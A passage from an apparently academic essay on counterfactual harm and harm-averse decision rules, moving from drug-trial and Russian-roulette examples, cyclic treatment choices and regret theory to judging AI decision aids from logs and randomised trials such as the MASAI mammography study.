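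The second step is correct for worlds A and B, but it is too strong if it means that trials never provide evidence of harm. The French employment experiment gave a lower bound on harm that was above zero, and the imaginary tuberculosis trial would too.

### Mueller and Pearl's case for counting harm

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should ask whether a treatment would help this particular patient, not only how it performs among similar patients. Ideally, a doctor would treat only those who would recover only if treated. Since nobody can identify all of these patients, Mueller and Pearl use the probabilities of benefit and harm, and interpret "first, do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight. They state no explicit rule, but Beckers and colleagues interpret them as recommending treatment when the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm.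 Harm-penalised utility favours treatment over the default under the same condition.

In Mueller and Pearl's best-known example, a drug raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49% in a trial, with nearly the same results for men and women. Outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, 70% of men take the drug. The recovery rate is 70% both among the men who take it and among those who decline it.

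Men who choose the drug and recover make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The trial shows that 49% would recover if every man took the drug, so none of the men who decline it would recover with it. Men who decline the drug and recover make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. This equals the recovery rate if no man took the drug, so none of the men who choose it would recover without it. The drug therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. Women's records and trial results together show that it benefits about 28% of women and harms none. Under the rule that Beckers and colleagues describe, a doctor with λ above 1.33 would give the drug to women but not to men.

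Sarvet and Stensrud can use the same data to avoid the harm without a counterfactual utility. They treat a patient's intended treatment as one more characteristic to record before deciding. Among men who want the drug, 70% recover with it and none without it. Among men who don't want it, none recover with it and 70% without it. A doctor who aims only to maximise recovery would therefore respect each man's choice. Nobody would be harmed, and 70% of men would recover, compared with 49% if all took the drug and 21% if none did. Sarvet and Stensrud also write that some notions of harm that Mueller and Pearl thought interventionists could not express have a clear interventionist formulation.

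This answer works only if the doctor knows what the patient would have chosen. If the patient is an unconscious man, the doctor must decide from the rates for all men. Giving him the drug raises his chance of recovery from 21% to 49%, but there is also a 21% chance that he would have recovered without the drug and it kills him. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about how much the risk of killing him should count.

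Appealing to medical ethics does not resolve this, since Sarvet and Stensrud do so too and the maxim is too short to settle which side is right. A better argument for the counterfactual side is that hidden mechanisms may become observable later. Suppose researchers stored blood samples from worlds A and B and years later learned to test them for robustness. They would find that, of the robust patients who took drug 2, 20% died in world A and none died in world B. So the claim that drug 2 harms 10% of patients was testable in principle even before the test existed.

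A doctor may also have evidence about the mechanism before such a test exists, perhaps from laboratory work on allergies. If that evidence makes world A 90% likely, the expected harm is 0.01 for drug 1 and 0.09 for drug 2. A harm-averse doctor would then choose drug 1, although no survival trial could confirm that it does less harm. Dawid and Senn could accept the laboratory evidence and still disagree with the doctor about values. They could say that the evidence shouldn't affect the choice, because it doesn't change either drug's chance of saving the patient.

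### Fixed outcomes and chances

Mueller and Pearl's approach assumes that each patient has a definite outcome under the treatment she did not receive. In a 2000 paper, Dawid called this assumption fatalism because it treats a patient's responses as attributes she has before anyone acts. Dawid and Senn argue that the assumption makes sense only if the state of the world and the laws of physics already determine everything that will happen. Even then, they say, events after treatment that affect the outcome are difficult to account for, and a doctor who lacks the information needed to predict the outcome can't use the assumption.

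Alternatively, a patient may have only a chance of surviving under an action not taken. Suppose that no patient is robust or frail, and that each untreated patient has a 50% chance of surviving, but nothing determines in advance whether she will. After a patient dies from treatment 2, there may be no fact about whether she would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues' formula still gives an expected harm of 0.1, because it weights each possible outcome by its probability.

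Treatment 1 is a harder case. It does nothing for 40% of patients, and half of them die. If we imagine running the disease again without the drug, each of those who died would have had a 50% chance of surviving, so treatment 1 would also have a harm of 0.1. By the same reasoning, a sugar pill given to everyone would harm 25% of patients, since half would die and half of those would have lived on a second run. To avoid this, we have to assume that an ineffective pill does not change the chance events in the patient's body. That is plausible for a sugar pill, but many real drugs affect the course of a disease in ways that make it unclear which events would have stayed the same.

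Whether we can say what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment depends on what causes the outcome. An inherited allergy is fixed before treatment, so it makes sense to say that an allergic patient would have reacted to a drug she never took. If the outcome depends on whether she later catches an infection in hospital, there may be no definite answer. A structural causal model can represent either case, so whoever builds it has to choose between them.

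### Whether people weigh caused deaths more heavily

The joint distribution matters only if caused deaths and unprevented deaths have different weights. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, as does giving it to someone it would save. Giving caused deaths more weight means treating an error of commission as worse than an error of omission.

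Experiments suggest that some people do this. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself cause deaths. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10. Someone who sets the limit at 5 accepts one caused death for every two prevented, which means a harm aversion of λ = 1.

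Another of their findings is closer to worlds A and B. People became more reluctant to vaccinate when told that all the vaccine's deaths would occur in a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. They were responding to a hidden difference between patients that had no effect on the death rate. Ritov and Baron regard both reactions as biases.

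Later results are mixed. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) had about 300 students and other adults decide whether to vaccinate when the vaccine was as risky as the disease, and a clear majority chose to vaccinate. They argued that earlier studies had exaggerated people's reluctance by asking for the maximum risk they would accept, and that anticipated regret explained the choices better than a general dislike of acting.

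Moral judgements show a clearer difference between causing harm and allowing it. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, repeated a classic experiment, this time with 313 participants. Participants read about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill and either recommends a food he knows will make the opponent sick or says nothing when the opponent orders it. They judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs of publication bias.

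The tennis player intends to cause illness, whereas a doctor who prescribes treatment 2 is trying to save the patient, so the stronger evidence comes from cases less like medicine. Also, the fact that many people share a preference does not show that a hospital or a machine should adopt it. With λ = 1, a harm-averse agent would refuse a vaccine that killed six and saved ten of every 10,000 children, and four more children in every 10,000 would die as a result.

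## Whether avoiding harm leads to inconsistent choices

A harm-averse agent that refuses such a vaccine accepts more deaths, and two recent papers argue that the choices of harm-averse agents are often inconsistent as well. In one, a player who wants to avoid harm picks the deadlier of two guns. In the other, a doctor switches from one tuberculosis treatment to the next, each time helping more patients than she harms, and eventually returns to the first treatment.

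### Two guns

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who must choose one of two guns, each loaded with one bullet, then spin its cylinder and fire it at himself. The default gun has six chambers, so it kills with probability 1/6. The alternative has seven, so it kills with probability 1/7. Anyone who wants to live should switch to the seven-chamber gun.

Under a utility meant to express "first, do no harm", the switch is worth 0.5 if it saves the player's life, −1 if it kills him, and 0 if it makes no difference. If the two spins are independent, 42 players divide as follows.

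| | Lives with seven chambers | Dies with seven chambers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with six chambers | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Dies with six chambers | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 36 | 6 | 42 |

The switch saves six players and kills five, so its expected value is

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21.

An agent with this utility keeps the six-chamber gun, although one more player in 42 dies than if it switched. An agent with harm-penalised utility makes the same choice for any λ above 0.2, including λ = 1, because switching raises the probability of survival by 1/42 but causes harm of 5/42.

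The result depends on assuming independence. If h is the share of players whom the switch kills, the share it saves is h + 1/42, and the value of switching is 0.5(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2. The agent therefore switches whenever h is below 1/42. Suppose a computer draws one random number between 0 and 1, and the player dies if it is below 1/6 with the six-chamber gun or below 1/7 with the seven-chamber gun. Everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would then also die with the six-chamber gun, so h is zero and the agent switches. Both guns are as deadly as before, and it is hard to see why a player should care whether a computer or a spin decides if he dies. The agent's sensitivity to a difference that survival rates don't show, which looked like an advantage in worlds A and B, looks like a fault here.

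Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to a different decision. A judge must either release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. Five sixths of people would avoid rearrest if released, and six sevenths would under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of people and leads to the rearrest of 12% who would have avoided it if released. They argue that a judge may reasonably choose release, because avoiding the harms of state coercion can matter more than preventing some rearrests.

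Release is a sensible decision, but the judge doesn't need a counterfactual utility to reach it. She could use a factual objective that scores each case 1 if there is no rearrest and subtracts a fixed penalty for imposing bail. Any penalty above 1/42 favours release. This objective also counts the burden of bail on the 30 people in 42 who would avoid rearrest either way, whom the asymmetric utility leaves out.

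### Averaging over chance first

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't conclude that harm aversion is always a mistake. They compare the guns with two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have another, unrelated one. The four groups of patients are the same sizes as the four groups of players. But while nothing about a roulette player determines which spin would kill him, switching antidotes would kill particular people because of their genetic condition, and Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that a doctor might give those deaths extra weight.

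One proposal is to separate the two cases with stochastic potential outcomes. A player's potential outcome under each gun is then a chance of survival instead of a fixed result. The agent calculates both chances before applying the asymmetric weights. The value of switching is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so it switches guns. In the snakebite case, each patient's genes fix the outcome under either antidote, so there is nothing to average. The value of switching stays at −1/21, and the agent keeps the old antidote.

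The new value for the guns, 1/84, is what the earlier formula gives when h = 0. When everyone has the same chances, averaging first sets harm to max(0, p0 − p1), the lowest harm consistent with the survival rates. An action is then harmful only if it lowers the chance of survival, as in Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist definition.

Chance alone does not change the answer. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) develops a theory of counterfactuals for processes that remain random however detailed the model is. Once a model includes every real cause, the theory treats the outcomes that different actions would produce as independent of each other. For two truly random spins, this again gives six players saved and five killed, so an agent that applied its weights player by player would still keep the deadlier gun.

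Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal therefore requires deciding what to average over. They describe a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. In any 42 consecutive numbers, seven are divisible by 6 and six by 7, the same group sizes as before. Each customer's outcome is fixed, as with the snakebite, but the number is unrelated to anything relevant about the person, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcome as chance. They regard this dependence on how we describe the problem as "a feature rather than a bug", because the decision-maker has to say what counts as harm.

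In the original two-treatment example, the harm of treatment 2 stays at 0.1 if robustness, allergy or both count as lasting traits of the patient. It falls to zero only if both count as chance. We can't tell from survival rates which description is right.

Koch and colleagues object that averaging first does not define a unique rule. Let y0 be 1 if the player survives with the six-chamber gun and 0 otherwise, and define y1 the same way for the seven-chamber gun. We can write the value of switching as "0.5 if y1 exceeds y0, and −1 if y0 exceeds y1", or as 0.5(1 − y0)y1 − y0(1 − y1). The two expressions agree for every individual player. But if we replace y0 and y1 with the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7, the verbal rule gives 0.5 and the formula gives −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil partly avoid this problem by defining their utility through the difference between the two outcomes, which yields 1/84.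 A doctor who has only rated how good or bad each of the four cases is would still have to choose a formula.

Koch and colleagues also point out that the averaged rule picks the gun with the higher survival rate, so the extra weight on harm has no effect. This is true when everyone has the same chances, but the extra weight can still affect the choice when chances differ between people. Suppose a drug raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80% in half of patients and lowers it from 50% to 30% in the rest. Overall survival rises to 55%, but Gelman and Mikhaeil's weights halve the average gain and count the average loss in full, so the drug's value is 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.10 = −0.025 and the agent withholds it. If doctors can't identify the two kinds of patient, a trial shows only the rise from 50% to 55%, and the agent again needs causal knowledge that the trial didn't supply.

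### A circle of three treatments

The roulette agent makes an unattractive choice, but it does not contradict itself. Sawant and Stensrud add a third option, weak antibiotics, to the tuberculosis example to try to show that avoiding harm can lead to a contradiction.

| Outcome and score | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year (1) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
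| Extensively drug-resistant infection (2) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Infection resistant to weak antibiotics (3) | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent infection (4) | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects (5) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects (6) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

All three options have an average score of 3.5. The doctor's rule is to switch if at least as many patients would benefit as would be harmed. No two options lead to the same outcome, so every switch leaves each patient better or worse off.

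Switching from strong to weak antibiotics harms only the patients whom the strong drug would cure and the weak one would not. The strong drug cures half of all patients, and between zero and one sixth of all patients would be cured whichever drug they took, so the switch harms between one third and one half of all patients. The same method gives the other ranges.

| Switch | Share better off | Share worse off |
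|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

The rule recommends every switch in the table under any coupling, so following it leads back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

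Knowing the full joint distribution wouldn't help. The population below fits all the outcome rates, and its healthier patients tend to do better under every option. (The paper misprints one outcome in the third group. The table uses the value that fits the stated rates.)

| Share of patients | Score with no treatment | Score with strong antibiotics | Score with weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
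| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this population, each switch in the cycle benefits two thirds of patients and harms one third. A patient who followed the rule and paid a small fee for each switch would end up with her original prescription and less money, which economists call a money pump.

Giving harm extra weight breaks the circle only if the weight is large enough. Suppose the doctor switches only if the share who benefit is at least w times the share harmed. In the population above, the circle remains for any w up to 2. If w is greater than 2, she would not switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong to weak ones, under any coupling.

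The rule counts patients regardless of how much each gains or loses, so being saved from death counts the same as avoiding the side effects of a cure. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge this, and recommend choosing a utility for each outcome and comparing averages. This always produces a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on the utilities chosen. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, ahead of weak antibiotics at 5 and no treatment at about 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

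### Ranking what would have happened

Gelman and Mikhaeil, and Sawant and Stensrud, both judge these choices against the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944). Its central theorem says that a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms if and only if the person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. In outline, the axioms are:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
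- Transitivity: if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R.
- Independence: if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a mixture of P and R to a mixture of Q and R in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, some mixtures of P and R are better than Q and others are worse.

The theorem doesn't restrict what the gambles are about. If they are about survival alone, harm-averse preferences can't satisfy the axioms. The two drugs in world A are then the same gamble, so an agent that prefers drug 1 would have to prefer a gamble to itself.

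Koch and colleagues instead define gambles over complete descriptions, which include the action taken, the person's characteristics, and the outcome she would have under every available action. Surviving with drug 1 is then a different result depending on whether she would have survived untreated. Harm-penalised utility assigns a number to each description, and the agent maximises the average. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies directly, so these preferences satisfy all four axioms.

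To get back to ordinary utilities, we have to add a fifth axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires indifference between two situations in which people with the same characteristics receive the same action and have the same distribution of actual outcomes. Drug 2 in world A and drug 2 in world B are such a pair, since they differ only in harm. Someone who accepts the fifth axiom must regard these situations as equally good, and someone who cares about harm will reject it. The other four axioms don't settle the matter. (A weaker axiom, which ignores only how the potential outcomes are correlated, leaves utilities whose averages trial data can determine.)

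The theorem answers the claim that any utility that depends on unrealised outcomes must be incoherent, but it doesn't make choosing the six-chamber gun more appealing. It would apply equally to someone who cared about the gun's colour, provided the descriptions included colour. Koch and colleagues accept that a utility can be reasonable in one setting and absurd in another, and argue that statisticians should leave the choice of utility to the decision-maker.

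Averaging over chance first can lead to inconsistent choices even when the descriptions are complete. Koch and colleagues consider a population in which switching guns saves everyone and another in which it kills everyone. Under the verbal rule, switching has a utility of 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. Switching also has a utility of 0 in a mixed population where it saves 40% and kills 60%, so the agent is indifferent between killing 60% and killing everyone, which violates independence. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula satisfies independence here, giving −0.2 for the mixture and −1 for killing everyone, but only because it ranks these populations by their change in average survival.

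The tuberculosis circle needs a different answer. According to Koch and colleagues, choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment and choosing weak antibiotics over strong ones happen in two different situations, so strong antibiotics count as a different option in each. No option then appears in two comparisons, and the preferences contain no circle. But a patient who pays for each change of prescription still loses money, however her choices are described.

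Koch and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of turning preferences over complete descriptions into a ranking of the treatments themselves. In the menu-dependent reading, which Sawant and Stensrud use, the agent compares each option only with the others on offer, and the resulting preferences can form a cycle. In the context-dependent reading, the agent fixes the full set of options at the start and evaluates each one against that set, even if some are no longer on offer. This always gives a consistent ranking. For example, each treatment could be scored by how many of the other two it beats, averaged over patients. In the four-group population, each treatment beats one rival for two thirds of patients and the other for one third, so all three score 1 and the doctor is indifferent.

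The drawback of the context-dependent reading is that an option nobody can choose may affect the choice between two others. Koch and colleagues give an example with one option that always succeeds and another that succeeds half the time. The certain option has a utility of 1 if a third option would have failed, and 0 if the third would have succeeded. The agent picks the certain option when the third succeeds a quarter of the time, and the uncertain one when the third succeeds three quarters of the time, even if the third is unavailable.

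### Regret theory

Economists had met the same difficulty four decades earlier. In 1982, David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people choose partly to avoid regret at how an option they turned down would have worked out. In the version of Bell's formula that Koch and colleagues use, the value of receiving y when the other option would have paid y′ is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)).

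The last two terms are positive when the chosen option yields more and negative when it yields less. A shortfall lowers the value by more than an equal surplus raises it. The parameter λ measures sensitivity to regret.

Like harm aversion, regret can separate options with identical distributions. Alice would never regret the trade that always adds $10 to her return, but she could regret swapping her investment for an unrelated one, although both options have the same distribution of returns. (Preference learning uses "regret" in a different sense.)

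Regret theory was meant to describe how people actually choose. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function that depends only on money explains both choices, because the first implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second implies that it is less. Koch and colleagues show that Bell's formula reproduces both choices if the gambles are independent and λ is at least 0.003. But at that value, missing out on $4,000 feels as bad as losing about $163,000, so the formula reproduces the choices only if people feel an implausible amount of regret.

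Regret theory can also produce circular choices, and Koch and colleagues restate a theorem about what it takes to avoid them. Suppose an agent compares options two at a time with a utility that treats both options alike, with neither as the default. Its choices are transitive for every set of gambles and every coupling only if the utility is an ordinary utility of the actual outcome plus a term that is the same whichever option it picks. That term can't affect the choice, so utilities of this kind always avoid circular choices only if regret makes no difference to the decision.

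### A fixed default and a moving one

This theorem does not apply to harm-penalised utility, which treats the default differently from the other options. If the default stays fixed, every option gets a single number and the agent ranks the options by that number. But the ranking depends on the default, as in the two-treatment example. For each default, the table gives the share of patients in the four-group population who would do worse than under that default.

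| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by strong antibiotics | Harmed by weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The order in each row is consistent, but a different option comes first in each. The default also affects the choice between the other two options. If weak antibiotics are the default but have run out, an agent that minimises the number of people harmed leaves patients untreated, although two thirds of them would do better with strong antibiotics.

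Measuring the size of each loss, as Richens and colleagues do, doesn't remove this dependence on the default. With the scores from 1 to 6, any departure from any default causes an expected loss of 2/3 of a point in this population. All three options have the same average score, so for every positive λ the default ranks first and the other two tie.

A fixed default can also become outdated. Medical researchers usually compare a new drug with the current standard of care. If strong antibiotics replaced no treatment as the standard, an agent with a fixed default would still judge new drugs by how patients would have done without treatment. Sawant and Stensrud's circle arises because they move the default after each switch, as often happens in medicine.

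Changing the default needn't lead to cyclic choices, provided the agent measures the size of each loss. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility leaves the current default only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm. Each switch therefore raises expected utility, so the agent can never return to where it started. If the agent would switch from a to b and then from b to c, it would also switch directly from a to c. For any patient, the loss in moving from a to c is at most the loss from a to b plus the loss from b to c, so the combined gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm of the direct switch. This result requires only that all three comparisons use the same joint distribution.

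The tuberculosis circle is therefore an objection to minimising the number of people harmed, but not to harm-penalised utility. With a moving default, however, a harm-averse agent may refuse an improvement because of where it started. An example is the four-group population with Sawant and Stensrud's scale of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and λ = 2. For a hospital that leaves patients untreated, switching to strong antibiotics gains 1.83 points on average and causes 0.67 points of harm, so it switches. For a hospital that already uses weak antibiotics, the same switch gains 1 point and again causes 0.67 points of harm, so it keeps the weak ones. The two hospitals have the same patients, causal model and values, but they give different treatments.

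## Judging an AI decision rule from logs and trials

The two hospitals in the last example knew how patients' outcomes under different treatments are related. A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI system usually knows much less. It may have a log of past decisions and their results, or at best a randomised trial comparing the system with usual practice. The hospital can use a trial to estimate average results and a range of possible values for harm, but a log may not be enough to estimate even the averages.

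### Logs and unrecorded reasons

Suppose a hospital is considering software that would recommend a drug to every patient with a certain disease. The hospital's log covers 100 past patients, and doctors chose which of them received the drug.

| Illness | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Severe | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
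| All | 50 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

*Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives these figures for an unnamed treatment and an unnamed patient characteristic. If the log omits severity, the hospital sees only the bottom row. Recovery looks twice as common with the drug, at 20% against 10%, so the software looks like an improvement.

The drug halves the recovery rate of mild patients, from 50% to 25%, and has no effect on severe ones. If everyone took it, 12.5% would recover, compared with 25% if nobody did. The bottom row is misleading because doctors gave the drug mostly to mild patients, who had a better chance of recovering anyway. Statisticians call this confounding. Even the corrected averages are reliable only if nothing besides severity influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery.

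Without data on severity, the log is compatible with a wide range of drug effects. Ten patients took the drug and recovered. The 50 who didn't take it might all have recovered with it, or none might have. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug could therefore be anything from 10% to 60%. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody took it could be anything from 5% to 55%.

| What the hospital has | Effect of the drug on recoveries per 100 patients | Patients harmed per 100 |
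|---|---|---|
| Log without severity | 45 fewer to 55 more | 0 to 45 |
| Log with severity | 12.5 fewer | 12.5 to 25 |
| Large randomised trial | 12.5 fewer | 12.5 to 25 |

The default here is no drug. The figure of 45 consists of the 40 patients who took the drug and didn't recover, all of whom might have recovered without it, and the 5 who recovered without it but might not have with it. Recording severity or running a trial lets us determine the average effect, but harm can still fall anywhere within the bounds derived earlier.

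A cautious decision rule can still harm patients if the hospital's log is incomplete. Rosenthal considers a policymaker who sees only treatments and outcomes and compares the lowest possible recovery rate under each policy. At least 10% would recover if everyone took the drug and at least 5% if nobody did, so the policymaker treats everyone, which halves the true recovery rate.

A log of decisions made by software can avoid confounding, because the log can store every input the software uses. But if the same inputs always lead to the same decision, the log contains no similar patients who were treated differently. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, exclude such logs by assuming that the system takes each available action at least some of the time, which they think is reasonable if it explores before settling on a policy. A hospital could meet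 this assumption by letting the software choose at random in a small share of cases where doctors have no clear preference. Confounding returns if doctors override the software for reasons they don't record.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Randomisation removes confounding because chance decides which people the AI system affects. MASAI, a large recent randomised trial in Sweden, tested AI support in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result.

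In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the trial used AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each one, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the standard-reading group.

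The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had set out to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% worse meets that standard. The result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

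Other results favoured AI support more clearly. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The default for measuring harm is standard reading by two radiologists. AI support harms a woman if she has an interval cancer that she would have avoided under standard reading. For example, the software might score her mammogram as low risk, and the only radiologist who reads it might miss a tumour that a second one would have seen. We calculated the harm and benefit ranges in this table from the published results. All figures are per 1,000 women.

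| Outcome | With AI support | With standard reading | Harmed by AI support | Helped by AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0 to 1.55 | 0.21 to 1.76 |
| Interval cancer of stage T2 or above | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0 to 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.91 |
| False alarm | 15 | 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |

(T2 and above usually means a tumour larger than two centimetres. The false-alarm rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.)

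About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer. Standard reading might have spared all or none of them, and the trial's rates would have been the same either way. In the false-alarm row, as in the original two-treatment example, the averages are equal, but AI support may have given up to 15 women in every 1,000 a false alarm that standard reading would not have, while sparing just as many others.

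The ranges were calculated as if the observed rates were exact. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the numbers of cases, runs from about 0.7 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support to 0.3 more. The lower bound on harm could therefore be as high as 0.3 per 1,000, and the upper bound could be as high as 1.92 per 1,000, the upper confidence limit for the AI group's rate.

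The two outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because a woman can have an interval cancer under either method only if she has a tumour, and a tumour that is hard for one pair of radiologists to see is often hard for others. Assuming independence would put harm at 1.547 per 1,000, almost the maximum. Assuming zero harm is also hard to defend, since some women lost a second reader.

The missing information could affect a hospital's decision. If only interval cancers matter, the net benefit of AI support over standard reading is 0.21 − λh per 1,000 women, where h is the number harmed per 1,000 and λ is harm aversion. AI support is preferable for any λ below 2.1 if h is 0.1, but only for λ below about 0.14 if h is 1.55. Researchers would need other evidence, such as readings of the same mammograms by both methods, to find out which value of h is closer to the truth.

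Counting interval cancers also leaves out some harms of screening. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Adding the interval cancers gives 7.95 and 6.76, so doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Since randomisation should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of tumours, most of these extra cancers would probably have been found later or never. A woman whose tumour would never have caused symptoms gains nothing from its discovery and may undergo unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks such tumours are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

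### A risk score for judges

When an AI system advises a person, a trial can randomise the advice but usually not the person's decision. Imai and colleagues describe such a trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In randomly selected cases, a judge saw the arrested person's scores on the Public Safety Assessment, a set of pretrial risk scores, and a recommendation based on them. In the other cases, the judge decided without this information.

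They wanted to know how the scores changed decisions for three kinds of people: those who would commit no new offence whether released or detained, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend only if released. Detaining someone from the first group restricts that person's freedom without preventing a crime, so it matters whether the scores make such detentions more common.

Their estimates rest on two assumptions. One is monotonicity, which rules out a fourth group, people who would offend only if detained. This assumes away the kind of harm in Koch, Imai and Strzalecki's bail illustration, where cash bail itself led to some rearrests. Monotonicity could be wrong if, for example, people lose their jobs because they were detained and some of them offend after release.

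The other assumption is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. Imai and colleagues need it because they randomised the scores, not detention. If the judge noticed something in the courtroom that predicted reoffending but the records left it out, the comparison between released and detained people would have the same flaw as the hospital's log. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect of the scores on the judge's decisions.

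A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), avoids both assumptions by addressing a narrower question. In the trial, the judge either accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. The judge makes a mistake by accepting a signature bond from someone who then offends, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. We can count the first kind of mistake directly, but not the second, because we can't see how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

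Randomly assigning cases to two ways of deciding lets us compare how often each leads to needless cash bail. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, the judge alone accepts signature bonds from 70, of whom 10 offend. With the scores, the judge accepts them from 75, of whom 11 offend. The number who stay out of trouble on a signature bond rises from 60 to 64. Because of the randomisation, both groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so the judge must be imposing needless cash bail on 4 fewer people. This inference assumes that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. In the actual trial, the recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy.

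The figure of 4 is an average effect. The scores might have spared 4 people needless bail and burdened nobody, or spared 9 and burdened 5 others whom the judge alone would have released without a deposit. If the judge's unaided decision is the default, only the second case involves harm. The method can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't show what the same judge would have decided about the same person without the scores.

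An additive utility is a sum of terms, each depending on the action and a single potential outcome. According to Koch and colleagues, a 2025 result by Koch and Imai shows that the averages of additive utilities depend only on the separate distributions of potential outcomes, and that additive utilities are the largest class of counterfactual utilities whose averages such data can determine. A penalty for needless bail is additive because it depends only on the action and on what the person would have done on a signature bond, whereas a penalty for bail that causes an offence is not, because it depends on the person's behaviour under both decisions.

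### Decision aids that shorten the list of answers

The way an AI system works sometimes makes an assumption about individuals easier to defend. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help people classify things, such as objects in images. Such a system narrows the possible labels to a prediction set, and the person must choose from that set. The system does harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong because of it.

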